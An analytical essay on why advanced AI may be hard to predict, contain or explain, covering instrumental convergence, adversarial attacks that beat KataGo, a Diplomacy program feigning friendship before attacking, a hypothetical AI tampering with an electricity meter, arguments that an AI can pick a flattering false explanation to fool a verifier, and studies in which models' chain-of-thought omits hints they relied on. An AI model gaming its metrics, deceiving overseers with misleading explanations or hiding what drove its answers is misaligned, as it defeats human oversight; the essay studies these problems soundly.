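In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a local friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. At each junction, he doesn't know whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. If there are ten junctions and he guesses at random, he has one chance in 59,049 of predicting the whole route. But he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if they had started from a different part of the city.

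His confidence comes from three beliefs about the friend, none of which specifies the route: the friend wants him to catch the flight, is good enough at planning to get him there, and knows the city.

One commenter objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, and asked whether gravity was a genius. Another replied that the two cases differ in what the observer needs to know. An observer who knows the odds of each bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. But knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win, because she also needs to know that he is trying to. The difference shows up when RandomBlue is compared with a "RandomPinball" that bounces according to the observer's own probabilities. The ball would still end up in the hole, but RandomBlue loses.

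A third commenter thought there was nothing strange about the airport example. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows what the temperature will be but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This is a good objection to the idea that the pattern is a sign of high intelligence. It also shows that the method is ordinary and has limits, since the forecast fails if somebody has secretly set the thermostat to 15°C or the night is too cold for the heater.

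Greater intelligence reduces doubt about whether an agent can achieve its goal, but not about what that goal is. Suppose the passenger is 95% sure that his friend means to take him to the airport and 99% sure that she can get there if she tries. Suppose also that they won't end up there by accident. His chance of arriving is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. If she were a perfect driver, it would be 95%. The remaining 5% is doubt about where she means to go, and if she means to go somewhere else, better driving makes her more likely to get there.

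This problem is not apparent in chess because Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, and everyone knows what counts as a win. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Observers can try to infer the goal from what the agent has achieved so far, but several goals may fit that record. If the warehouse AI has lowered the electricity bill every month for a year, its goal may be to use less power or to make the meter show a smaller number. The owner could not tell which until the AI found a way to tamper with the meter.

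It is also hard to judge an agent's competence in a new area. Deep Blue had beaten strong players before anyone had to bet on it, but an agent doing something for the first time may have no such record. And knowing that an agent is competent doesn't help predict whether it will beat an equal, as when two copies of Deep Blue play each other.

Finally, if we know only that an agent will reach its goal, we know little about what else will happen. Yampolskiy notes that any desirable state of the world can be reached in infinitely many ways, and he believes that the great majority are unsafe or have bad side effects. The owner may correctly predict that the bill will fall without foreseeing that the AI will switch off the freezers. This problem doesn't arise in chess, where players care only about the result and not about how many pawns are left.

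### When the goal is unknown

People can still predict some things about an agent whose goal they don't know. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine. Someone who found metal pipes in it could guess that the builders wanted something that would keep its shape. Superconducting cables, which carry current without losing energy, would suggest that the builders wanted to move power efficiently. Even without knowing what the machine was for, she could conclude that intelligent beings had designed it.

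This reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. An observer may therefore be more certain of an agent's subgoals than of its final goal.

| What the passenger knows | What he can predict | What he cannot predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver wants to reach the airport and knows the way | They will arrive | The turns |
| The driver is competent, but he doesn't know where she is going | She will keep the car on the road, and refuel before a long drive | Where they will end up |
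| The driver wants to reach the airport but may not know the way | She will look for signs or directions | Whether they will arrive in time |
| Only what the car can do | They will not be 500 miles away in an hour | Almost everything else |

The last row is Nielsen's kind of prediction, and the second row is instrumental convergence. Bostrom's forecast about space also belongs in the second row, because matter and energy are useful for so many purposes that he could expect a superintelligence to collect them without first saying what it would want them for.

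How far the instrumental goals of different agents converge is disputed. Yampolskiy says that such goals are "universal" and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them, citing earlier work instead of arguing the point himself. He also suggests that these goals reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible.

It is more defensible to call these subgoals useful for most large or open-ended goals than to call them "universal". An agent with a small goal, and enough resources already to achieve it, gains little from acquiring more. An agent whose only goal was to switch itself off would gain nothing from staying in operation. The forecast therefore still depends on having at least a rough idea of the agent's goal.

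Even where the forecast holds, an observer would not know the system's final goal, which is what people most want to know. A system with the goal of curing every disease and one with the goal of covering the planet in solar panels would both have reasons to acquire energy, computers and money.

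## Cognitive uncontainability, or strategies people could not think of or recognise

An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a particular domain, relative to an observer, if the observer cannot hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind. For example, the warehouse owner may know that her AI is trying to lower the electricity bill but overlook some of the ways it could do so.

Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if it will consider some possibilities, or whole classes of them, that the observer didn't think of. Yudkowsky adds that the observer cannot make sharp predictions about what the agent can and can't do. This is more useful than the literal definition, that an observer can't hold all of the agent's options in mind, which would cover almost everybody. A chess game can go 197,281 different ways by the time each player has moved twice, and nobody has all of them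 in mind, even when playing against a child.

An observer can sometimes make such predictions without listing anything. The novice who can't foresee a chess program's plans still knows that it won't knock over the board, so the program is containable for her in the room, even though it is uncontainable within the game.

No agent, however clever, is uncontainable in tic-tac-toe, because people can play the game perfectly. There are only 255,168 possible games, many of them rotations or mirror images of each other. Yudkowsky points out that the agent is containable only while it can only mark squares. He imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, which perfect knowledge of the rules would not help the opponent foresee.

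### Rich domains

Yudkowsky and others use the term "richness" for the difference between a tic-tac-toe board and the room around it. *Rich domain*, a short page on the AI Alignment Forum, gives two conditions for a rich domain, both relative to the observer's intelligence. The domain must be too large and irregular for the observer to find all the best strategies, and the observer's knowledge of how it works must not let them easily rule out particular events or results. The page's examples range from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as pure sets of rules, through tic-tac-toe in the real world, to the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole.

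Chess meets the first condition much better than the second. Nobody can search every possible game, but it is easy to prove that a bishop starting on a light square will never reach a dark one.

Arbital counts a domain as rich only if more thinking leads to better solutions, so a large number of options is not enough. This excludes problems like opening a combination lock with twenty dials. The lock has 10^20 settings, but a wrong setting gives no hint of the right one, so a genius will do no better than anyone else.

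Richness also depends on the tools available. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) lists the small Go boards for which programs have worked out the result of perfect play. These include the 5×5 board and most rectangular boards of up to 30 points. Nobody has come close to doing the same for the standard board, which has 361 points.

### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of uncontainability with an 11th-century woman who wants to cool her house. She could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river and run it over the floor. But if she saw a drawing of an air conditioner, she would have no reason to expect it to work, because she doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a motor. Even if she drew the design herself by accident, she wouldn't recognise it as a solution.

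A strongly uncontainable agent can win with options that people "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand" even if they glimpsed them beforehand. A strategy can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Poker provides an example of a strategy that people had imagined but didn't recognise as good. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, including one about Libratus, a program that beat champion poker players in 2017. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalled that when there was $100 in the pot, people would bet perhaps $25 to $150, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Good players knew that such "overbets" were legal, but many had ignored the idea because they associated it with bad players. After losing to Libratus, they began to use it.

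People can sometimes recognise a correct answer that they could not have found. If somebody multiplies two very large prime numbers together, nobody else may be able to work out the primes from the result, but anyone who is given the primes can check the answer by multiplying them on a computer.

| Strategy or solution | Observer | Imagined it? | Could have invented it? | Would recognise it if shown? |
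| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running river water over the floor | 11th-century householder | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Overbets | Many top poker players before 2017 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number | Anyone today | No | Not in a practical length of time | Yes |
| The air conditioner | 11th-century householder | No | No | No |

Only the air conditioner meets all three conditions. Even then, the householder fails to recognise it only in advance, since she can feel the cold air once somebody switches it on.

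### Surprised by a weaker player

An agent can be uncontainable because it is smarter than the observer. By Vinge's principle, an agent that plays a rich game at a superhuman level will make some moves that people can't predict. But Yudkowsky notes that an AI could also surprise people even if it is less competent than they are, by searching among strategies that people have difficulty handling.

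*Rich domain* mentions an old example in which an evolutionary algorithm produced a clock circuit by using transistors to form a radio. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a design and keeps the versions that score best. This process involves no understanding of radio, but also no preconceptions about what a clock circuit should look like.

The best-documented case of a weaker agent winning this way comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary started with a random neural network and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network to see which moves KataGo favoured, and it learned only from its own side of the games. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

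The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched over 2,000 times as much on each move.

It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before the capture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that such rings are rare in the games the program plays against itself. KataGo learns from those games, so it had trained on too few rings to judge them well.

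People had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. But after studying the adversary's games, one of the researchers, a Go expert, could use the strategy without a computer's help, and he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People had not foreseen the strategy but could easily learn it, while KataGo couldn't recognise it even when it was nearly complete on the board. KataGo had all the rules, so an observer can fail to recognise a winning strategy through bad judgement as well as through missing facts.

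KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched only a little. After further training, though, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version at a much stronger setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them:

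- A KataGo version from May 2024 had practised against many more of these positions. It lost 56% of its games to a newly trained adversary.
- Another version went through nine rounds in which the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn. The last attacker still won 42% of the time.
- The researchers also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original type was to blame. It lost 78% of its games.

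All of these defenders searched deeply enough to play at or above the level of top human players. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring, which people find easy to deal with once they know about it. KataGo had trained on many examples of the ring but still couldn't handle it in general. This is a reason to be cautious about the idea that an observer can contain an agent by studying the surprises it has already produced. But people did learn the general idea from examples, so the difficulty may be specific to how these programs learn.

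### Arguments for the strong form

One of the two main arguments that a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable is that it would act in rich domains whose rules people only partly know. Arbital's example is human psychology. People's minds are complicated, nobody has a complete theory of them, and many of the tricks that exploit them were surprising when first discovered.

Dharna and colleagues' collection includes an account of an AI finding a trick of this kind. Meta built the program Diplodocus to play a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, recalled a game in which it moved into his home territory, which players often treat as an act of war. It then made a series of moves to support his units. These moves had no tactical purpose, so he took them as an offer of friendship and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus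 immediately launched a crippling attack.

Zijlstra didn't foresee this, but he easily understood it afterwards, and a friend watching might have warned him. His case is good evidence that programs can find unforeseen ways to manipulate people, but it doesn't show that they can find ways people would fail to recognise. The argument from psychology must also assume that the unknown parts of the mind contain something as unfamiliar to us as refrigeration was to people in the 11th century.

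The other argument is historical. People in the 10th century would have greatly underestimated what 20th-century technology could do, even though they had the same kind of brains as their descendants. A much smarter agent should presumably have at least as great an advantage over us. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if our generation were the first whose picture of the world had no important gaps.

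### Arguments against it

People do know the rules of some domains very well, though. Chemists have measured very precisely how substances react and understand the physics behind it, so they can be confident that not even a superintelligence will turn lead into gold by mixing it with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

This kind of knowledge rules out particular results, but it is much less useful for identifying the ways to reach possible ones. A chemist can be sure that no chemical reaction will turn lead into gold and still be unable to list every poison that someone could make from the contents of a kitchen cupboard. An agent can therefore be strongly uncontainable in its methods even if people know exactly what it can't do.

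The Fermi paradox provides a weaker limit. The universe is very large and old, yet nobody has found any sign of visitors from elsewhere. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, visitors could have reached us from much further away, and their absence would be even harder to explain. This is some evidence that no agent, however intelligent, can travel faster than light, but it is weak because there may be no other civilisations. It also has no bearing on abilities that wouldn't be visible from another star, such as skill at persuading people.

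A third argument is that some limits on prediction apply to the AI too. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with an object whose position changes once a second. Its new position in metres is the square of the old one, minus 1.9. This rule is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting position soon grows into a large one. If the first measurement is wrong by a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, the forecast is useful for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately extends this only to 74 seconds.

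Each extra decimal place of accuracy therefore extends the forecast by about four seconds. Even with measurements accurate to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, the forecast would last only about three times as long as the first one. The paper also cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days, whoever makes them. It concludes that superintelligent machines may be only modestly better than people at predicting and planning.

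The mathematics is right, but the conclusion about planning doesn't follow. Chaos rules out plans that depend on knowing exactly what will happen weeks ahead, but does little to limit plans that correct themselves along the way. For example, an air conditioner keeps a house at 20°C all summer without forecasting the weather, because its thermostat responds to the temperature as it changes.

The paper's other evidence comes from chess. Once the program Stockfish was examining about half a million positions, doubling that number changed its choice of move only about 5% of the time. But the paper also reports that AlphaZero, a program built on a neural network, beat Stockfish overwhelmingly. A different method could therefore find better moves even though extra search gave Stockfish diminishing returns.

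### What the 11th century lacked

The historical argument is the most persuasive one for the strong form, but it shows only that people at a particular time lack knowledge they could later learn. The householder was as capable of learning as anyone alive today. If someone taught her about pressure, temperature and electricity, she would see why the air conditioner should work. Her example isn't evidence for the much stronger claim that a superintelligence would use ideas nobody could ever teach us.

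The comparison is also selective. A medieval merchant shown double-entry bookkeeping for the first time could probably have worked out its advantages within days, but a medieval surgeon told to wash his hands before operating would have had no good reason to believe that this would help, because nobody knew about germs. Later centuries produced both kinds of improvement, so we should expect an AI's surprises to include both.

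The facts that people learned between the 10th century and the 20th came from a very large number of people doing experiments over hundreds of years, not from thinking harder about what was already known. An AI that starts with human knowledge would also need new facts to become strongly uncontainable. Experiments would take time and equipment, and people might be able to watch them. The AI might instead find something everyone had missed in existing data, which would be much harder to notice. How far ahead it could get this way is an open question, and the history of technology doesn't settle it.

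### Finding and checking

People may be able to judge a strategy they would never have thought of. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 is right.

Computer scientists have studied this gap in detail. The 3SAT problem is to decide whether each letter in a list of conditions can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. One condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 100 letters, there are about 10^30 ways to set them, but checking any one of them only requires reading down the list. 3SAT belongs to a class called NP, the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a quick method that solves 3SAT in every case.

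A plan against an opponent is harder to check, because it has to work whatever the opponent does. Suppose two players each have ten options at every turn. If they take three turns each, there are a million possible games. Someone checking one player's complete plan has to consider only the opponent's choices, which leaves 1,000 games. But if the players take twenty turns each, there are still 10^20 games to check.

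Go is a problem of this kind. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) describes an earlier proof that deciding who can win from a given position under Japanese rules is EXP-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, where the work may multiply each time the board gets a little bigger. If every winning position had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, so would every "yes" answer to any other problem solvable in exponential time, which most computer scientists doubt. These results are about the hardest positions on boards of any size, but in many real positions a player can easily check that a move wins.

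So a checker can't always expect a proof, and players usually rely on judgement instead. The most famous example is a move by AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. On move 37 of the 10 March game, it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, later said that players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose the move.

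Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised the team that was improving it. According to a report on cur.at, he was puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. Marc Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that he and his colleagues watching at DeepMind's London office spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge.

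Move 37 is therefore a case of weak uncontainability. Experts hadn't thought of it, but it didn't depend on any rule or fact they lacked, and at least one of them, Fan Hui, saw its point in about ten seconds. This shouldn't count as a check in the strict sense, because he saw that the move made sense but didn't show that it was the best move or that it would win. He also knew AlphaGo's play better than almost anyone, so he had more reason than most to look for a purpose in a strange move.

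What people can foresee also changes as they learn. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on each other. When this measure is high, one move can affect several unsettled fights at once. It has been higher in professional games since 2016 than before, and is now close to the level in games between strong programs. AlphaGo can't fully explain the rise, which began around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than professionals. Human players have come to play more like the programs, but they aren't as good at it and make more mistakes as these fights accumulate.

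### When checking needs unknown facts

Someone checking a move in Go knows all the rules of the game, but an 11th-century householder checking a design for an air conditioner doesn't know all the physical laws it relies on. She can check whether the parts fit together and whether she can afford the copper, but not whether the finished machine will cool her house.

She could ask the designer to explain the missing facts. If nobody else knows them, she must either trust the designer or test the facts herself. Some tests are easy, such as squeezing air in a pump and feeling it get warmer. But a long explanation might depend on hundreds of such facts, and she would need to know which ones mattered.

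The checker could also switch the machine on, since experiments can correct her judgement as well as a designer's. Dharna and colleagues mention that a computer program proposed physics experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later found to work. But a trial is a good check only if failure would be harmless and the important effects appear quickly, where somebody is looking.

The air conditioner itself is an example of what a trial can miss. Around 1930, chemists developed CFCs, a new group of refrigerants that were popular because they didn't burn and weren't poisonous. Anyone who tested a machine that used them would have felt cold air and found nothing wrong. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, an effect that nobody testing a machine in 1930 would have known to look for.

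## Unexplainability, or why an accurate explanation may not be simple enough

People who can't check an AI's plan themselves can ask for an explanation. Yampolskiy claims that some decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, which he calls unexplainability.

His reasoning starts from the size of modern neural networks, which may base a decision on billions of numbers. An explanation that leaves most of them out is less accurate. An explanation that includes them all is a copy of the network, and tells people nothing they can use. (Whether anyone could follow a long but accurate explanation is a separate question.)

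### The loan decision

Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant, called features, to decide whether to approve a loan. The applicant would learn little from a list of all hundred features and every weight in the network (the numbers that determine how strongly one part affects another). The bank could instead name the one or two features that mattered most. Yampolskiy objects that this would be inaccurate, because the others also contributed, and the network might have decided differently without them.

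Whether the short answer is inaccurate depends on what the applicant asked. Brcic and Yampolskiy criticise the definition of unexplainability because it doesn't specify what to measure accuracy against.

Suppose the network gives each applicant a score and approves anyone who scores above 0. One applicant's income and repayment record add 6 points to her score, and the other 98 features together can shift it by at most 5 points in either direction, so her score is at least 1. If the bank tells her that it approved the loan because of her income and repayment record, that explanation is fully accurate, because the other features affected her score but couldn't have changed the decision. It would be inaccurate only if she had asked something else, such as why her score was 7.3 rather than 7.2.

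Computer scientists call an answer like the bank's a sufficient reason, meaning a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The software would reject any paper with both features.

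Some decisions have no short sufficient reason. Suppose each of the hundred features moves the score up or down by 0.1. No set of 50 features can guarantee approval, because the other 50 could cancel them out, so the shortest sufficient reason includes 51 features. But a better explanation is that more features counted for the applicant than against her, which is completely accurate and easy for anyone to understand.

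The number of factors in a decision therefore doesn't determine whether it has a simple explanation. A network would be harder to explain if its features interacted without any pattern, as if the bank had tossed a coin for every possible combination and stored the results. Yampolskiy's claim covers only some of a superintelligence's decisions, so one explainable loan decision doesn't refute it. But he would need to show that a superintelligence's good decisions sometimes lack a pattern in this way, and the loan example doesn't show that.

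### The compression argument

Yampolskiy's other argument is more general. One can encode any decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a single whole number. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision, so Yampolskiy treats explaining as a kind of lossless compression, like zipping a file. Because some numbers can't be compressed, he concludes that some decisions can't be explained.

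He is right that some numbers can't be compressed, for the same reason that no zip program can shrink every file. Very few can be shortened by much. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 2,047 of 10 bits or fewer, so fewer than 1 in 512 of the 20-bit strings can be shortened by 10 bits or more. The same limit applies to longer strings, including ones as long as the description of a large neural network.

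However, this is a fact about all possible strings, and a trained network is not a typical one. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Someone could describe its network by writing down the rules, the training program and the starting point of the random number generator. Anyone could then run the program again and get the same network, as long as the computers behaved in exactly the same way. This description would be far shorter than a list of the network's weights.

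AlphaZero's training program may be a short description of how it plays, but nobody could read the program and learn why AlphaZero had sacrificed a bishop. A description can also be easy to understand even when it can hardly be shortened, as with a list of random phone numbers. So even a proof that a decision was incompressible would not show that it was unexplainable.

The argument also relies heavily on the size of the whole model. But Yampolskiy requires an explanation to keep only what is relevant to the decision, and for the bank's approval that may be just two features. If so, it doesn't matter whether anyone can compress the rest of the network. In their later survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list unexplainability as unproven.

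### Finding a sufficient reason

Even if a decision has a short sufficient reason, finding it can be hard. It was easy for the loan because the features' contributions added up. In most neural networks, features interact, so a large debt might count against a young applicant but not an older one. The bank then can't find the reason by adding up the worst that each of the other features could do.

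It could try every combination of them instead. But if the other 98 features each have two possible values, there are about 3 × 10^29 combinations. A computer that tested a billion a second would take about ten trillion years.

Barceló and colleagues showed that probably no quick method works for every network. They compared linear models, which add up contributions as in the loan example; decision diagrams, which work like flow charts; and multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. In this table, "quick" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means a quick method would also solve problems such as 3SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

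| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| Do these features guarantee it? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Hard | Quick | Hard |
| With these features fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? | Quick | Hard | Hard |

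Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network is especially hard. Even a machine that could solve any 3SAT problem instantly probably could not do it quickly.

One of these questions is also hard for flow charts, despite their reputation for being easy to understand. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that this is true even of decision trees, the simplest kind. The paper also recounts a proof that accepting a reason that works with high probability, instead of always, leaves the problem very hard for models written as lists of logical conditions.

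These results give good grounds to doubt that a bank could always produce a sufficient reason on demand. But they concern how long the search takes, so they don't support the claim that some decisions are unexplainable even in principle. The complete list of an applicant's features is always a sufficient reason, and a search given enough time would find the smallest one. The results are also about the hardest networks, and the ones people use may be easier. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of interpretability, and they recognise that most researchers define interpretability in terms of people.

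An AI might be able to find reasons that people can't, but people would then need to check them. A single counterexample is enough to show that a reason is false. If the network refuses another applicant with the same income and repayment record, then those two features didn't guarantee approval. But a true reason may have no short proof, and failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that none exists.

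### Accuracy and simplicity

Yampolskiy considers whether an AI could avoid the problem by making only decisions it knows it can explain. He thinks people should discourage this, because the AI would no longer make the best decisions it could, which might be unsafe. He also quotes other researchers' view that the most accurate models are usually hard to explain and that the most interpretable ones are usually less accurate.

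Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, challenged this supposed trade-off in 2019. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that some American courts use. Rudin recommended using simple models for important decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

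The case for simple models is strong for decisions like loan approvals, where the bank has a table of facts about each applicant. It is much weaker for language, since nobody has written a short list of rules that can answer questions as well as a language model. A superintelligence acting in the world would probably face problems more like language. Still, how much a system loses by sticking to explainable decisions depends on the alternatives. For example, a chess program with two winning moves loses nothing by choosing the one whose purpose is easier to explain.

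Rao (2025) states the trade-off mathematically in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. The paper treats an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. Its central theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from the model's output for at least one input.

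The proof is short. If the simple program gave the same output as the model for every possible input, it would be a short program for doing what the model does, so the model would be equally simple.

This is correct but doesn't rule out much. The one input might describe an applicant who will never exist, and then the simple program would be right about everyone who ever applies. An applicant may also care only about how the network treats people like her. Rao shows that, for a given level of complexity, the best imitation of a model around one input is at least as accurate as the best imitation of it everywhere.

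The theorem is also about how well the explanation agrees with the model, not which of them is right. Two models could disagree about a few applicants and still be equally good at predicting who will repay. A bank could therefore replace a complicated model with a simple one of the same accuracy, as Rudin recommends, without contradicting Rao.

Another drawback of Kolmogorov complexity here is that it ignores how long a program takes to run. AlphaZero's network would count as fairly simple because a short program can rebuild it, even though that program might have to play millions of games before choosing a move.

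Rao then argues that no system of regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The argument applies at most to explanations that imitate an entire model. A law giving people the right to know why a bank had refused them a loan would require much less.

### Choosing a flattering explanation

A short explanation can also mislead even if it is accurate as far as it goes. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe this problem in a theorem they call the unfairness of explainability. It concerns an AI that makes decisions, an explainer (which may be the AI itself) that describes them, and a verifier who can veto a decision if she doesn't like the explanation.

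According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, the only perfectly correct explanation is a complete record of the computation, or in their words, "I did it, because of how I did it." The verifier can't follow such a record, which is why she needs an explanation. But many simpler explanations fit the same decision, and she can't tell which is true. A dishonest AI can therefore make a harmful decision and present whichever explanation makes it look harmless. They add that the AI gains more from this the better it understands the verifier.

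Many explanations can fit even a simple decision. Suppose a bank's AI refuses an applicant because of the neighbourhood she lives in. The application form has a hundred yes/no questions. For each question, a rule that refuses everyone who gave her answer and approves everyone else would fit her refusal. The AI could cite any of these hundred rules, or any of the 4,950 pairs of questions. At least one of these explanations would very likely sound respectable.

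The verifier can check the explanation much more easily if she can run the AI again. If the AI says it refused the applicant for having no savings, she can submit the same form with savings added. If the AI still refuses, the explanation was false. She could also find the true rule herself by changing the answers to half of the questions, seeing whether the decision changes, and then halving the remaining questions again. If only one question matters, she needs at most seven tests.

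The theorem is therefore most worrying for decisions that nobody can repeat, such as whether to buy a company, or for rules much more complicated than these. Brcic and Yampolskiy call their proof a sketch and point out that the problem already exists without AI, for instance in courts and politics. They also note that separating the explainer from the decision-maker makes deception harder, because the AI must then predict how somebody else will explain its decision.

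### How often models mention a planted hint

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They can test this by planting a hint in a question. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Researchers at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded using a hint, the models learned to use the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

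Young (2026), who reports these figures in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Young then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

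It did in 69.7% of cases. The rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. The type of hint and the method of judging both made a large difference. Young's alternative method searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the alternative method |
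| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. A phrase search counts any mention of what the professor believes, but Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that belief. For example, a model might mention the professor and then claim to have reached the same answer independently.

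The scores depend so much on the judge that no single percentage is very reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test but only 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler possibility is that final answers are often brief and omit most of the reasoning, including the hint.

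None of this is evidence for unexplainability. In these experiments an accurate and simple explanation exists, because the researchers know that adding the hint changed the answer. The models could have written that they chose C because the professor did, but often they didn't. The large differences between models also suggest that the failure depends on how developers train them, rather than being an unavoidable limit.

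### Leaving something out

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from tests like these. A chain of thought can't include everything that affected an answer, so one that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They first tested three small models from Meta and Google and found the usual result. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether it affected the answer. The answer changed in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint, but much less often in many other settings.

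In another experiment, they took the reasoning a model had written after seeing a hint and gave it to the same model with the hint removed from the question. This made the model more likely to choose the hinted answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer and wasn't just a justification added afterwards.

That is good evidence that the text matters, but the text can still be a poor explanation. For example, a bank official might decide to refuse a loan after a phone call from his manager, then write a memo about the applicant's debts. The committee reads the memo and refuses the loan because of it. But the memo leaves out the phone call, which is what the applicant would most want to know about.

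Zaman and Srivastava also asked the models for many explanations of the same answer, in case one was too short to include everything. With 16 explanations, Google's Gemma model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra explanations made little difference when the hint was an answer key in the question's data or a pattern of black squares marking the right option.

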